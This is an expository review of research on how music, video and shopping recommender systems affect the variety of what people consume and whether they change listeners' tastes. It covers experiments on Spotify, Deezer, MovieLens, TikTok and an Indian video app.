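
Samsun Knight finds that moderate random error in a recommender system's predictions can raise listeners' long-run welfare. Errors reduce how often overplayed music is recommended and give listeners some of the repeated exposure they need to come to like unfamiliar music. Too much error does harm because the recommendations then make too little use of the system's information.

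Suppose the service is set to play Ben techno but sometimes plays something else by mistake. Half of the mistakes are fado songs, and the other half are music he will never enjoy, which scores 0.

| Share of sessions that are mistakes | Ben's average score in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.8 |
| 20% | 7.1 |
| 40% | 6.6 |
| 60% | 5.5 |

Even the best error rate gives Ben much less than the 8.9 he would get from planned alternation. Noise helps here because it corrects a worse mistake, so a platform that accounted for familiarity and planned far enough ahead would not need it. According to Dolan, the gain from noise is clearer when the model includes three or more items, because more items then keep an unfamiliar one out of the feed.

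Samsun Knight illustrates the argument with hip-hop. It began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades after its first commercial success to become the best-selling genre in the United States. He argues that an algorithm that tested it on disco listeners in 1978 would have recorded low engagement and stopped promoting it. That may be true of a system that makes one decision for everybody. A personalised recommender could instead have found the minority who took to hip-hop quickly and let it spread from them, which is closer to what happened. More accurate recommendations also don't always favour what is already popular. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations on Netflix moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

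Scores may also rise because Ben would always have liked fado but needed several hearings to find out. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed preferences but doesn't know them, and who estimates them from how much she enjoyed past combinations of things. She learns little from more experience if the combinations never vary. For example, if Ben hears fado only as background music in noisy restaurants, he can't tell whether he dislikes the singing or the noise.

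In their model, offering people the usual popular combinations slows learning, and breaking up those combinations speeds it. Ben could therefore learn more from one evening of fado at home than from ten more restaurant dinners. But if he is acquiring a taste, he needs repetition.

### What the evidence covers

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) describes one of the few experiments that follow listeners after the recommendations stop. The researchers recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music, and analysed the answers of 94. For four weeks the participants listened as usual. For the next four they heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday, and for the last four they received no mixes. One group's mixes covered 20 genres, while the other's contained only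 trance.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether participants would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, and so on up to every day. Openness rose slightly during the four weeks of mixes. A month after the mixes ended, it was no longer statistically significantly different from its starting level. This fits a short-lived effect better than an acquired taste, although with so few participants the study could easily have missed a small lasting change.

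According to the abstract, diversity increased openness, but the statistical comparison showed no clear difference between the two groups. Diversity did affect curiosity. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened a playlist of the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group tended to like the music less. By the end, its members also agreed more strongly that electronic music is a varied genre. That may be a first step towards hearing finer differences, but the researchers did not test what people could tell apart.

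The trial was also very short for a test of Samsun Knight's model, with 20 mixes of three minutes each, or one hour of music. The varied group heard each genre in only one session, so it never reached a third hearing, let alone a tenth. The typical participant also began at 4 on the five-point scale, willing to listen for an hour twice a week, which left little room for improvement. Every participant heard some electronic music, so the trial had no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without it.

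At the end of the study, participants rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.7 out of 5 and recalled it as 3.1 before the study. Their memories may not be reliable, because they also remembered being neutral about listening to it, although they had reported considerable openness at the start.

*The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) studies whole countries and models taste as something that changes with each encounter, as a listener balances the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. In the simulation, algorithmic curation sharply reduces the variety of what people consume once the curation passes a certain threshold. Listeners with more cultural capital, meaning knowledge and experience of culture, resist the effect better. If that is right, the early education that Mill relied on would protect people from a narrow feed as well as help them choose.

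They compared the model with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The comparison can show whether the model is plausible, but it cannot isolate the effect of algorithms, because the four countries also differ in language, broadcasting, festivals and much else. The welfare argument does not depend on the comparison. If people adapt to a poor selection by coming to prefer it, their choices cannot show that the selection is good. The same applies to Ben, who would choose techno over fado on any given evening but would enjoy himself more if he had alternated them for a year.

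None of these studies measured taste over years. Sguerra and colleagues had logs covering two months, Porcaro and colleagues had questionnaires covering three, and Samsun Knight's model has no human participants. To measure long-term changes in taste, researchers would have to spend several years following people who use different recommenders and regularly test their taste away from the app. Dolan suggests easier options, such as comparing listeners who rely on algorithms with listeners who rely on human curators, or checking streaming records for faster burnout after personalisation arrived. But people who choose human curators may be more adventurous to begin with, and streaming records show consumption, not taste.

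### What patience costs a platform

Samsun Knight recommends that platforms lengthen their tests, track how familiar their recommendations have made users with each style, and explore more than seems worthwhile in the short run. Longer tests delay every decision that depends on them. They also keep some users on what may be the worse version for years, and by the time the results arrive, the catalogue and the rest of the app have changed.

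Exploration sacrifices more enjoyment when the listener never comes to like the new music. Suppose Ben's enjoyment of fado had stayed at 2 however often he heard it. Over three sessions, he would have had 12 points less enjoyment than with techno. He would then have enjoyed techno more after the break, and in this example that gain makes up the loss over the next eight sessions. The service benefits only if Ben stays that long, and its records would probably show the gain as due to techno and the loss as due to the experiment. The model of Cao and colleagues predicts even less exploration when the user is impatient and there is a rival app.

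An easier method is to track whether a score is rising as well as how high it is. After three sessions, Ben's score for the fado he could learn to love has risen from 2 to 4.1, while his score for the fado he will never like is still 2. *Ex2Vec* (2023) describes a recommender model that uses this kind of information, characterising users and songs by how interest changes with exposure. The method should work for tastes that begin to grow early, but it would miss a genre that sounds like noise for six months before it starts to make sense. Real scores also vary so much from day to day that a two-point rise could be chance.

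Another problem is that a platform may not get the return on the tastes it develops. Ben keeps his consumption capital if he cancels his subscription. Once one service has accepted his early skips and taught him to like fado, any other service can play it to him. Companies face the same problem when they train staff who may leave. Easy switching therefore weakens a platform's reason to invest in users' tastes, though it protects users in other ways. A subscription service with loyal customers has more reason to invest than a free app that people use alongside several others. A school or a public broadcaster doesn't need to recover the cost from the same listener.

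Ben could also choose to put in the time to acquire a taste for fado himself. A service could ask for his consent, as Ashton and Franklin propose, and warn him that the first few sessions may be dull. He would then be less likely to leave for a rival after his early skips, because he would know that the dull sessions were meant to help him develop the taste.

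## What recommendation does to the range of things people consume

A listener can't acquire a taste for fado without hearing some, so it matters how recommendation affects what people play and buy. Some researchers who have studied streaming services and shopping sites report that recommendation narrows consumption, while others report that it widens it. They often disagree because they compared recommendation with different baselines, or because some measured the variety in each person's consumption and others measured the variety across all users.

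### An experiment with podcasts

In spring 2019, Spotify ran a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report the results in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020). Each subscriber saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For just under half of them, a neural network chose podcasts to suit their music listening. The rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same sex, age group and country. Since both groups received recommendations, the experiment tested the effect of making them more personal.

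Personal recommendations increased podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. The number of users who played at least one podcast rose by 36 percent, while those who would have played one anyway streamed slightly less.

To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues used Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. Each person's score is the Shannon entropy of their streams,

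$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of streams in category $c$. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams evenly between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcasts, the average was 11.5 percent lower with personal recommendations. The two sets of listeners were not quite alike, because personalisation had drawn in extra people, but Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar fall of 11.3 percent for those who would have listened either way.

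Across all subscribers, though, average variety rose by 21 percent, because people who play nothing score 0 and personal recommendations left fewer people at 0. With 36 percent more listeners and 11.5 percent less variety per listener, the overall average comes to 1.36 × 0.885, or about 1.2 times the original. Personal recommendations narrowed the listening of people who would have found podcasts anyway, and led other people to listen to podcasts when they otherwise would not have.

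The fall also depends on how podcasters label their shows. About 68 percent of podcasts have a single category, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream of the others among their categories. *World's Best Parents* has four categories, so a person who plays nothing else scores 1.39, twice the score of the person who alternates between comedy and sport. If popular shows tend to have more labels than niche ones, part of the fall comes from the labels, but Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much.

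Personal recommendations also made listeners differ more from one another. Holtz and colleagues compared each person's mix of categories with the group's average mix, and their measure of the gap grew by 6 percent. They describe this as a rise in aggregate diversity, but it does not measure how varied the group's combined listening is. Suppose four people play four genres. If each plays a different one, the formula gives 0.25, and if all four divide their time equally among the genres, it gives 0, although the group's combined mix is the same in both cases. The measure therefore tends to rise when individuals specialise, so the fall in individual diversity and the growing differences between people are partly the same finding. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the reported scores are 0.710 without personalisation and 0.753 with it, but with 13 categories the printed formula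 cannot give more than about 0.52.

The recommendations also affected what people played elsewhere in the app. Streams from other sources, such as search, rose by 10 percent, and among people who had any, these streams were 3.3 percent less varied. Some of this effect may come from people returning to a show that Spotify had recommended. The row of recommendations disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so people who wanted another episode often had to look for it elsewhere. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared.

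### Shoppers who explore in the same direction

Unlike the study by Holtz and colleagues, *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) included a group that saw no recommendations. It covered 1.14 million visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer over two weeks in August 2013. A tenth of the visitors saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", another tenth saw a version based on purchases instead of views, and the rest saw no panel. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of other customers to predict what a customer will want and ignores the attributes of the goods.

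Both panels concentrated sales, but the one based on purchases did so more strongly and also led people to buy more kinds of goods together. The last row of the table shows how many other subcategories shared at least one buyer with a leading subcategory.

| Purchases on the whole site | No panel | Purchase panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best-selling subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of the five best-selling subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
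| Subcategories that shared buyers with one of the top five, on average | 36 | 52 |

Film sales followed the same pattern. Customers who saw the purchase panel bought across genres more often. But comedy's share of their purchases was 11 percentage points larger than the share of action, the top genre among customers who saw no panel. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the panels help people explore, but that similar people end up exploring the same things.

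This is a problem for condition 3, which relies on other people's example to offset a supplier's influence. The panel shows shoppers what others have bought, but the retailer's software selects whose example each shopper sees. Hayek's consumers looked at their own neighbours, whom no shop had chosen for them.

Purchases per buyer rose by 5 percent with the purchase panel. Goods at every level of popularity sold more, though the popular ones gained most. A maker of obscure board games could therefore sell more of them and still lose market share. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on whether the maker needs a certain number of sales to stay in business or a certain market share for retailers to keep stocking its games.

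The experiment gives much weaker evidence about individuals. Only 16,774 people bought anything, and most bought one item. Lee and Hosanagar gave each buyer a Gini coefficient across all 963 of the site's subcategories at the level they used. Someone who buys from one subcategory scores 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979. All three groups averaged about 0.9984. The measure mostly reflects whether a person bought one kind of thing or two that fortnight, and it showed no consistent difference between the groups.

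Molaie and Lee (2022), in *Economic corollaries of personalized recommendations*, ran a randomised field experiment with two systems, one using neural collaborative filtering and the other using deep content filtering, which matches items by their own attributes. The systems reduced the variety of what individuals bought, but variety across all customers could rise or fall depending on the design. A content filter can recommend a product that nobody has bought yet, because it only needs a description, whereas a collaborative filter needs a few purchases first. Content filtering therefore gives new and obscure products a better chance, at least in principle.

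### The same listener with and without guidance

Anderson and colleagues analyzed what more than 100 million Spotify subscribers listened to in July 2019. For each subscriber, they separated the music the person chose, by searching or playing their own collection, from what Spotify calls programmed listening, and applied their similarity score to each part. The programmed part was less varied for the vast majority of subscribers.

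People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also played more from their own collections, and less programmed music, than people whose listening became less varied. But this doesn't show that programmed music narrows what people listen to. As Anderson and colleagues point out, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they want a change. Programmed listening also included playlists by human editors, and a playlist tends to have a theme whether a person or an algorithm compiles it.

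The variety of music each listener played was fairly stable. Variety scores had a correlation of 0.72 between consecutive months and 0.56 between months a year apart. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign of an inherent trait. Spotify could also be part of the cause, since offering someone the same sort of music every month would help keep their score steady.

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about variety. Among equally active users of the free version, those with the most varied listening were up to 35 percentage points more likely to be paying a year later than those with the least varied. Subscribers with varied listening were also less likely to leave. But a one-week experiment on 540,000 free users gave Spotify a reason to recommend similar music. Playlists ranked by similarity to a listener's past choices got 26 percent more plays among specialists, and 10 percent more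 among generalists, than playlists ranked by popularity. If variety does make people stay, a one-week test would not detect it. Samsun Knight calls this kind of error myopia.

A person's consumption may also narrow over time without a recommender. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) followed users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films. (A "filter bubble" is the writer Eli Pariser's term for the ever smaller range of content that personalisation might show someone.) The recommended films became slightly less varied over time, but consumption narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues showed a similar pattern on Last.fm. However, the MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous from the start.

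### Streaming users and everyone else

The clearest report of widening, *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025), uses a 2018 survey to make a much broader comparison, between French people who used streaming platforms and similar people who did not. It measures variety by the number of genres people said they consumed. Using a platform increased variety in music, films and television, by far the most in television, and made people's consumption more cosmopolitan.

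Coavoux and Aussant count this as evidence against the filter bubble, but they did not compare streaming with and without recommendations, and subscribers also get a huge catalogue at no extra cost per item. They suspect that streaming works mainly by changing cultural markets and less by changing how people experience culture. They matched users with non-users who had similar recorded characteristics, so they cannot rule out differences that the survey missed. For example, someone who is curious about Korean drama has a reason to subscribe and would probably name more genres even without subscribing.

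They also found that the platforms increase the social gap in variety, which fits Mill's worry about the uncultivated.

*Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that streaming expands what people listen to and makes listeners more alike, but leaves aggregate diversity largely unchanged. To see how all three can happen at once, suppose Ana plays only pop and Ben plays only rock, in equal amounts. If both switch to an even mix of the two, each hears twice as many genres and their mixes match, but their combined listening is still half pop and half rock.

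### One evening or one week

The answer can also depend on the period and the unit that a researcher picks. In *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) studied which artists about 50,000 users of the French music service Deezer played, with varying amounts of help from algorithms. Their conclusions differed markedly depending on whether they looked within listening sessions, across sessions, or across different ways of using the service. Overall, the results suggested that algorithms bring people more novelty than they find for themselves, but within a narrower range of music.

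In a hypothetical example, Dev picks songs by the same three artists every evening for a week, one folk, one jazz and one rap. An algorithm would have given him ten unfamiliar artists each evening, all from a single genre that changed each night.

| | Dev's own choice | The algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Artists in one evening | 3 | 10 |
| Genres in one evening | 3 | 1 |
| Genres in the week | 3 | 7 |
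| New artists in the week | 0 | 70 |

The algorithm widens his listening according to three of these counts and narrows it according to the other. If it had played folk every night, he would still have heard seventy new artists, but only one genre all week.

How recommendations relate to variety also depends on the kind of listener. *Follow the guides* (Villermet and colleagues, 2021) analysed a year of listening by about 9,000 people and found "no blanket answer". CNRS News, a magazine from the French national research centre, describes the study's four types of listener: one relies mainly on playlists by editors, another prefers algorithms, and the other two mostly choose for themselves, one of them almost entirely. An average over all four could hide opposite patterns. For instance, someone who uses a streaming service as a personal music library may listen to less varied music than someone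 who lets an editor choose.

Users can also narrow what an algorithm offers. Shakespeare and Roth combined usage records and survey answers from Deezer users. Users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but they chose to play less new music than the algorithms recommended. In such a case, a platform that trains on what people play will learn to offer less novelty than they say they want. This bears on condition 5, that choices express what people think they should want. But it is easy to say yes to novelty in a survey, and some of the new songs may just have been poor recommendations.

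### Why both answers can be right

Much of the conflict arises because studies make different comparisons. Suppose Carla would hear four genres a month on the radio. She would hear nine with a streaming subscription and no recommendations, because she could play anything she thought of. She would hear eight if the service also showed her what was popular with women her age, and six if it gave her personal recommendations. A survey comparing streaming users with other people would find an increase from four to six, while an experiment like Spotify's would find a decrease from eight to six. Both would be correct, but neither would compare her six genres with the nine she would hear with the catalogue and no recommender.

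| Researchers | What they compared with recommendation | Variety within one person | Pattern across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular in the person's demographic group | Lower among listeners | People differ more |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | No clear change | Sales more concentrated |
| Anderson and colleagues | The same person's own choices | Lower | Not the question |
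| Coavoux and Aussant | People who do not stream (for streaming as a whole) | Higher | Larger social gap |

Self-selection affects these comparisons to different degrees. The two experiments in the table assigned recommendations at random, so a difference between the full groups is very probably an effect of the recommendations. Anderson and colleagues avoid comparing different kinds of people, but each person still chose when to use a programmed playlist. The reliability of Coavoux and Aussant's comparison depends on how well their matching worked.

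The last column also mixes two kinds of measurement. Holtz and colleagues measured how much listeners differ from one another, while Lee and Hosanagar measured how unevenly sales are spread across products. People can grow more different while sales become more concentrated, for example if half of Carla's friends move to one hit and the rest scatter among small genres. So the two experiments conflict less than the papers suggest.

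The results also reflect the systems of their time. The retailer's 2013 software typically showed six products and updated its similarity scores every three days. Spotify's 2019 row of podcasts did not change during the experiment, while a current video feed can adjust within minutes. These experiments cannot show whether faster learning would narrow consumption more, by concentrating sooner on what a person responds to, or less, by detecting boredom sooner.

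### Which songs get released

Recommendation can also change what there is to choose from, because musicians and record labels respond to it. In *Playing to the Algorithm*, Schnidman (2026) built an economic model of Spotify using 160 million listening sessions from 2018 and the service's daily charts. In the model, a label releases a song if it expects the revenue to cover the cost of making and promoting it. Schnidman estimates that this cost has a median of $1.9 million for songs that reach Spotify's top 200. Revenue depends on both whether the recommender offers a song and whether people play it, and the same trait can help with one and hurt the other. For example, listeners were more likely to play longer songs, but the recommender was more likely to offer shorter ones.

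Schnidman then estimated what 749 songs from the first nine months of 2018 would have earned under other recommendation systems. If Spotify had recommended songs at random, 248 of them would have been unprofitable, and the benefit to listeners would have been 1.9 percent lower. If it had recommended songs in proportion to their popularity, 452 would have been unprofitable and the benefit would have been 5.3 percent lower, while a few stars would have earned much more. These estimates favour the liberal argument, since personal recommendations support more competing songs in the model than either alternative does. They also suggest that a ban on using personal data for recommendations could reduce the supply of music.

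The effect on the sound of music is less clear. With random recommendations, the songs that survived would be only about 3 seconds longer on average than all 749 songs. The 8 seconds given in Schnidman's summary is the difference between the survivors and the songs that would disappear. Those two groups differ much more in tempo, with an average of 140 beats per minute for the survivors and 94 for the rest. Schnidman concludes that recommender systems have reduced the overall variety of music, yet these figures imply that personal recommendations keep many slow songs from disappearing.

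The calculation can only remove songs from the 2018 list, not add the longer songs that labels might have made for a recommender that favoured them, so it could understate the effect on length. Schnidman also found that the average song on Billboard's Hot 100, a chart of American hits, became about 40 seconds shorter as streaming and recommenders arrived. The way services pay artists is another possible cause. Most pay by share of total streams, and an hour of three-minute songs produces twenty paid plays, compared with fifteen for four-minute songs.

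The estimates changed considerably as Schnidman revised the model. In the October 2024 version, the estimated cost of a top-200 song was $80,000 and the estimated loss from random recommendations was 4 percent. In the August 2025 version, the estimated cost was $170,000 and songs would become 33 seconds longer. In all three versions, fewer songs would come out and listeners would be worse off, so the direction is more believable than any of the amounts. The model includes only songs that reached the top 200, so it provides little evidence on whether recommendation helps or hurts a fado singer with a few thousand listeners.

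## Whether tastes change or only what people are shown

People's consumption can narrow without any change in their tastes. Ben may still love rock even if his streaming service plays him only techno. The service may have stopped offering rock by mistake, after he left techno on while cooking for a few evenings.

To find out whether a listener who has been shown mostly techno has changed his taste, researchers have to remove or alter the recommender and watch what he plays. If he plays rock as soon as he is offered both genres, only his exposure had narrowed. If he still picks techno months later, his taste has probably changed, though habit could produce the same choices. Switching the old recommender back on would not be a fair test, because by then it would have learned from different logs and could recommend different music to two people with identical tastes.

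### A feed of random posts

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Kalra worked with an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. In February 2023, the company gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed that ignored their history and kept another 6 million on the usual feed for comparison. The new feed was random only in that the company replaced each user's profile with a random one close to the average, so people saw roughly what an average user sees.

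Kalra studied 231,814 active users who read Hindi and focused on "toxic" posts, which Google's Perspective software scored as abusive. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

| First month | Effect of the random feed |
|---|---|
| Time on the app | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |

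Views of toxic posts fell from about 19 a month to 14. Roughly half of the drop came from people viewing fewer posts overall, and the other half from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they viewed. According to the announcement of a later talk by Kalra (Oxford Internet Institute, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, 2026), the drop was mainly due to people with a strong interest in such posts using the app less.

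If people shared a fixed fraction of the posts they saw, shares of toxic posts would also have fallen by 27 percent. Kalra concludes that tastes barely changed and that users went looking for what the feed no longer showed them. The first conclusion fits the figures better than the second, because posts that people found by searching made up only 0.004 percent of shares. A simpler explanation is that someone who likes to forward one toxic post to his friends every evening will forward a larger fraction of them when he sees fewer.

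The 20 percent of users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment now saw 49 percent fewer and shared 34 percent fewer. In a survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms. The 20 percent who had seen the fewest went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13, but did not share more. These results support condition 1, that no single supplier can determine a person's wants. The company could change what people saw, but users with the strongest taste for toxic posts turned to its rivals. Users without that taste did not acquire it, although three extra posts a month is very little added exposure.

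Kalra also estimates that showing people 1 percent less toxic content reduces their toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent. That figure comes from a model in which each user's taste is fixed and the feed matters only as a sign of what is socially acceptable, so the estimate can't show whether tastes change.

The random feed ran until the end of 2023, but her results on sharing cover only the first month. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, most of whom answered after the experiment had ended, the two groups had the same political attitudes, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. This is some evidence against a lasting effect, but a person's taste for angry posts may change while their politics stay the same. A better test would offer both groups the same posts in 2024 and compare what they shared.

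### Knowing about a film and expecting to like it

A recommendation can change what someone chooses without changing their taste, either by making them aware of an item or by giving them information about it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects in an experiment on MovieLens, the film recommendation site. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films from the first group. In a survey, it showed users posters of films from the second group and asked how much they expected to like each one. It did neither for the third group.

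| Films | Watched within six months | User opened the details page |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recommended nor in the survey | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| In the survey only | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Recommended | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Awareness alone added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added 1.8. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), a later analysis of the experiment, also finds that information matters more than awareness, particularly for less experienced users.

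The comparison probably overstates the role of information. A recommended film appeared at the top of the home page, where one click led to its trailer and synopsis, while a film in the survey appeared only as a poster that users could not click on. Some of the difference may therefore come from prominence and convenience. The site also doesn't stream films, so the researchers relied on users to report what they had watched.

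These results suggest how consumption could narrow while taste stays the same. Aridor and colleagues found that people prefer films they feel sure about, and that watching one film makes them surer about similar ones. If Carla watches a heist film because the site recommended it, she will have a better idea of what other heist films are like. She may then choose another one over a musical she would have enjoyed just as much, even though she doesn't like heist films any more than before.

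This kind of learning helps her only if the information is accurate. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people false predicted ratings for television programmes and jokes. The ratings people then gave moved towards the false ones, even though they had just seen the programme or read the joke. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. In 2018 the team reported that people would also pay more for songs with higher star ratings, even when the researchers had assigned the stars at random.

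People may have enjoyed the programme more because they expected to, or they may have been unsure how many stars to give and used the displayed number as a guide. Uncertainty about the rating scale less easily explains why people paid more for a song, but they may also have been unsure what a song was worth. The experiments measured immediate reactions, so they don't show a lasting change in taste. But if displayed predictions influence ratings, a recommender trained on those ratings can have its errors reinforced. If Ben gives a dull film four stars because the site predicted four, his rating makes the prediction look accurate.

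### When the system is wrong about the user

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that seems to have corrected an error of this sort by accident. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, each under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For each user in a random tenth of the platform's users, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until that user had been shown one.

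The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most about one recommendation in 3,200 over the eight days it lasted. During those days, total use in the treated group was 2.2 percent higher than in the control group, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.8 percent higher. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six more weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

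Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that they would watch. The sleep reminder provided that evidence, and the platform adjusted their feeds. This resembles the self-confirming equilibrium in Samsun Knight's model, where a platform never collects the data that would prove it wrong.

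If this is right, a feed can be narrow because the system underestimates the range of a person's tastes. The users' tastes were already wider than their feeds, and anyone who judged them by what they watched would have underestimated that range too.

The researchers could not observe the platform's estimates of users' tastes, so they inferred the error in them from its effects. The changes in the feed continued after the campaign ended, and they were largest in categories popular with fans of celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that users had just come to like the app more.

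Other results fit the theory less well. Celebrity videos rose only from about 8.1 to 8.2 in every 400, while games rose from 15.7 to 16.3. The theory predicts the largest changes for users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance. Only 18 percent of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the whole effect came from those extra viewers, one short clip nearly doubled their night-time use, which would be a surprisingly large effect.

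Some people may instead have got into the habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of videos. But people may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, so a late-night habit could change the mix too.

Correcting the platform's picture of its users did not clearly help them. The campaign told people to go to bed, but they stayed up. The platform may have learned more about what Dev will watch on impulse while moving further from what he wanted on reflection, which was sleep.

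### Whether users can redirect a feed

Users who think the system has misjudged them can try to correct it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well this works on TikTok with software-controlled accounts. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed. Within 200 videos, the topic took up between 38 and 45 percent of the feed. In the feed of a new account that skipped every video, cooking took up 8.5 percent, and fitness and betting 1.5 percent each.

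The researchers then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. In a first test with cooking, accounts that kept watching got 30.5 percent cooking videos. Those that skipped the topic got 16 percent, and those that marked each cooking video "Not Interested" got 4.75 percent, about the same as a new account. In ten of fifteen further runs, the "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping, and in the other five it worked about equally well. TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it.

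Finally, some accounts began watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when such an account got significantly more of these videos than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

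A relapse is sometimes what the user wants. Someone who gave up cooking videos for a month and then missed them would want them back. A man trying to stop gambling would not want betting videos back, but he might watch a few on a bad evening. TikTok gets the same signal from both. Condition 5 requires choices to reflect what people think they should want, and here the button is the only signal that does so directly. A control that treated pressing it as an instruction to follow until the user cancelled it would serve the gambler better and only slightly inconvenience the cook.

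Unlike these accounts, real users like, share and comment, and they follow several interests at once. Few would reject a topic so consistently for 200 videos.

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic. They interviewed two people, recorded 1,719 of their interactions with short videos, and trained a model to imitate each of them. After 800 videos on new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili, the number of categories in the feed had fallen by 20 percent for one imitation and 40 percent for the other. The researchers had fixed the imitations' tastes in advance, so all of the narrowing was in what they were shown, as it is in any audit that uses simulated users.

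Zhao and colleagues then reversed each imitation's behaviour, so that it lingered on what it used to skip. They measured how much the mix of categories changed on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The scores ranged from 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to 0.34 on Bilibili. In the highest-scoring case, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 percent of the feed, and musical performances appeared among the top categories. But no matching account kept its old behaviour for comparison, so new videos or chance may have caused some of the change. The test also involved only two people, which is too few to rank the three platforms.

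Audits like these may go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier ones. Some of the original code was incomplete or had disappeared, and TikTok had changed. An earlier audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 watching a video for longer had more influence. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also become less alike, with their similarity falling from 35 percent to about 10 percent.

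Part of the disagreement may come from faulty tools. When Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. Those made by real people on the website were also mostly missing, but actions in the mobile app were recorded. A researcher auditing TikTok through the website could therefore conclude that it ignores likes when it had never recorded them. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the mobile app, but their figures describe TikTok at only one point in time.

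The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a blunter control. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. How much this helps depends on how platforms design the option. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed, after a digital rights group complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the profiled one.

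Figures on how many people use the option would be hard to interpret on their own. Low use could mean that people like personalised feeds, don't know about the alternative, or find it dull. Kalra's results suggest that dullness would matter, since time on the app fell by a third when the feed ignored people's interests. Comparing platforms that remember the choice with those that make users repeat it would be useful.

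### Political opinions after a change of feed

Researchers have tested the effects of feeds on political opinions more often than their effects on tastes. In a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. In experiments published in 2025, Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use a site built to resemble YouTube, with either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views, although the exposure was brief.

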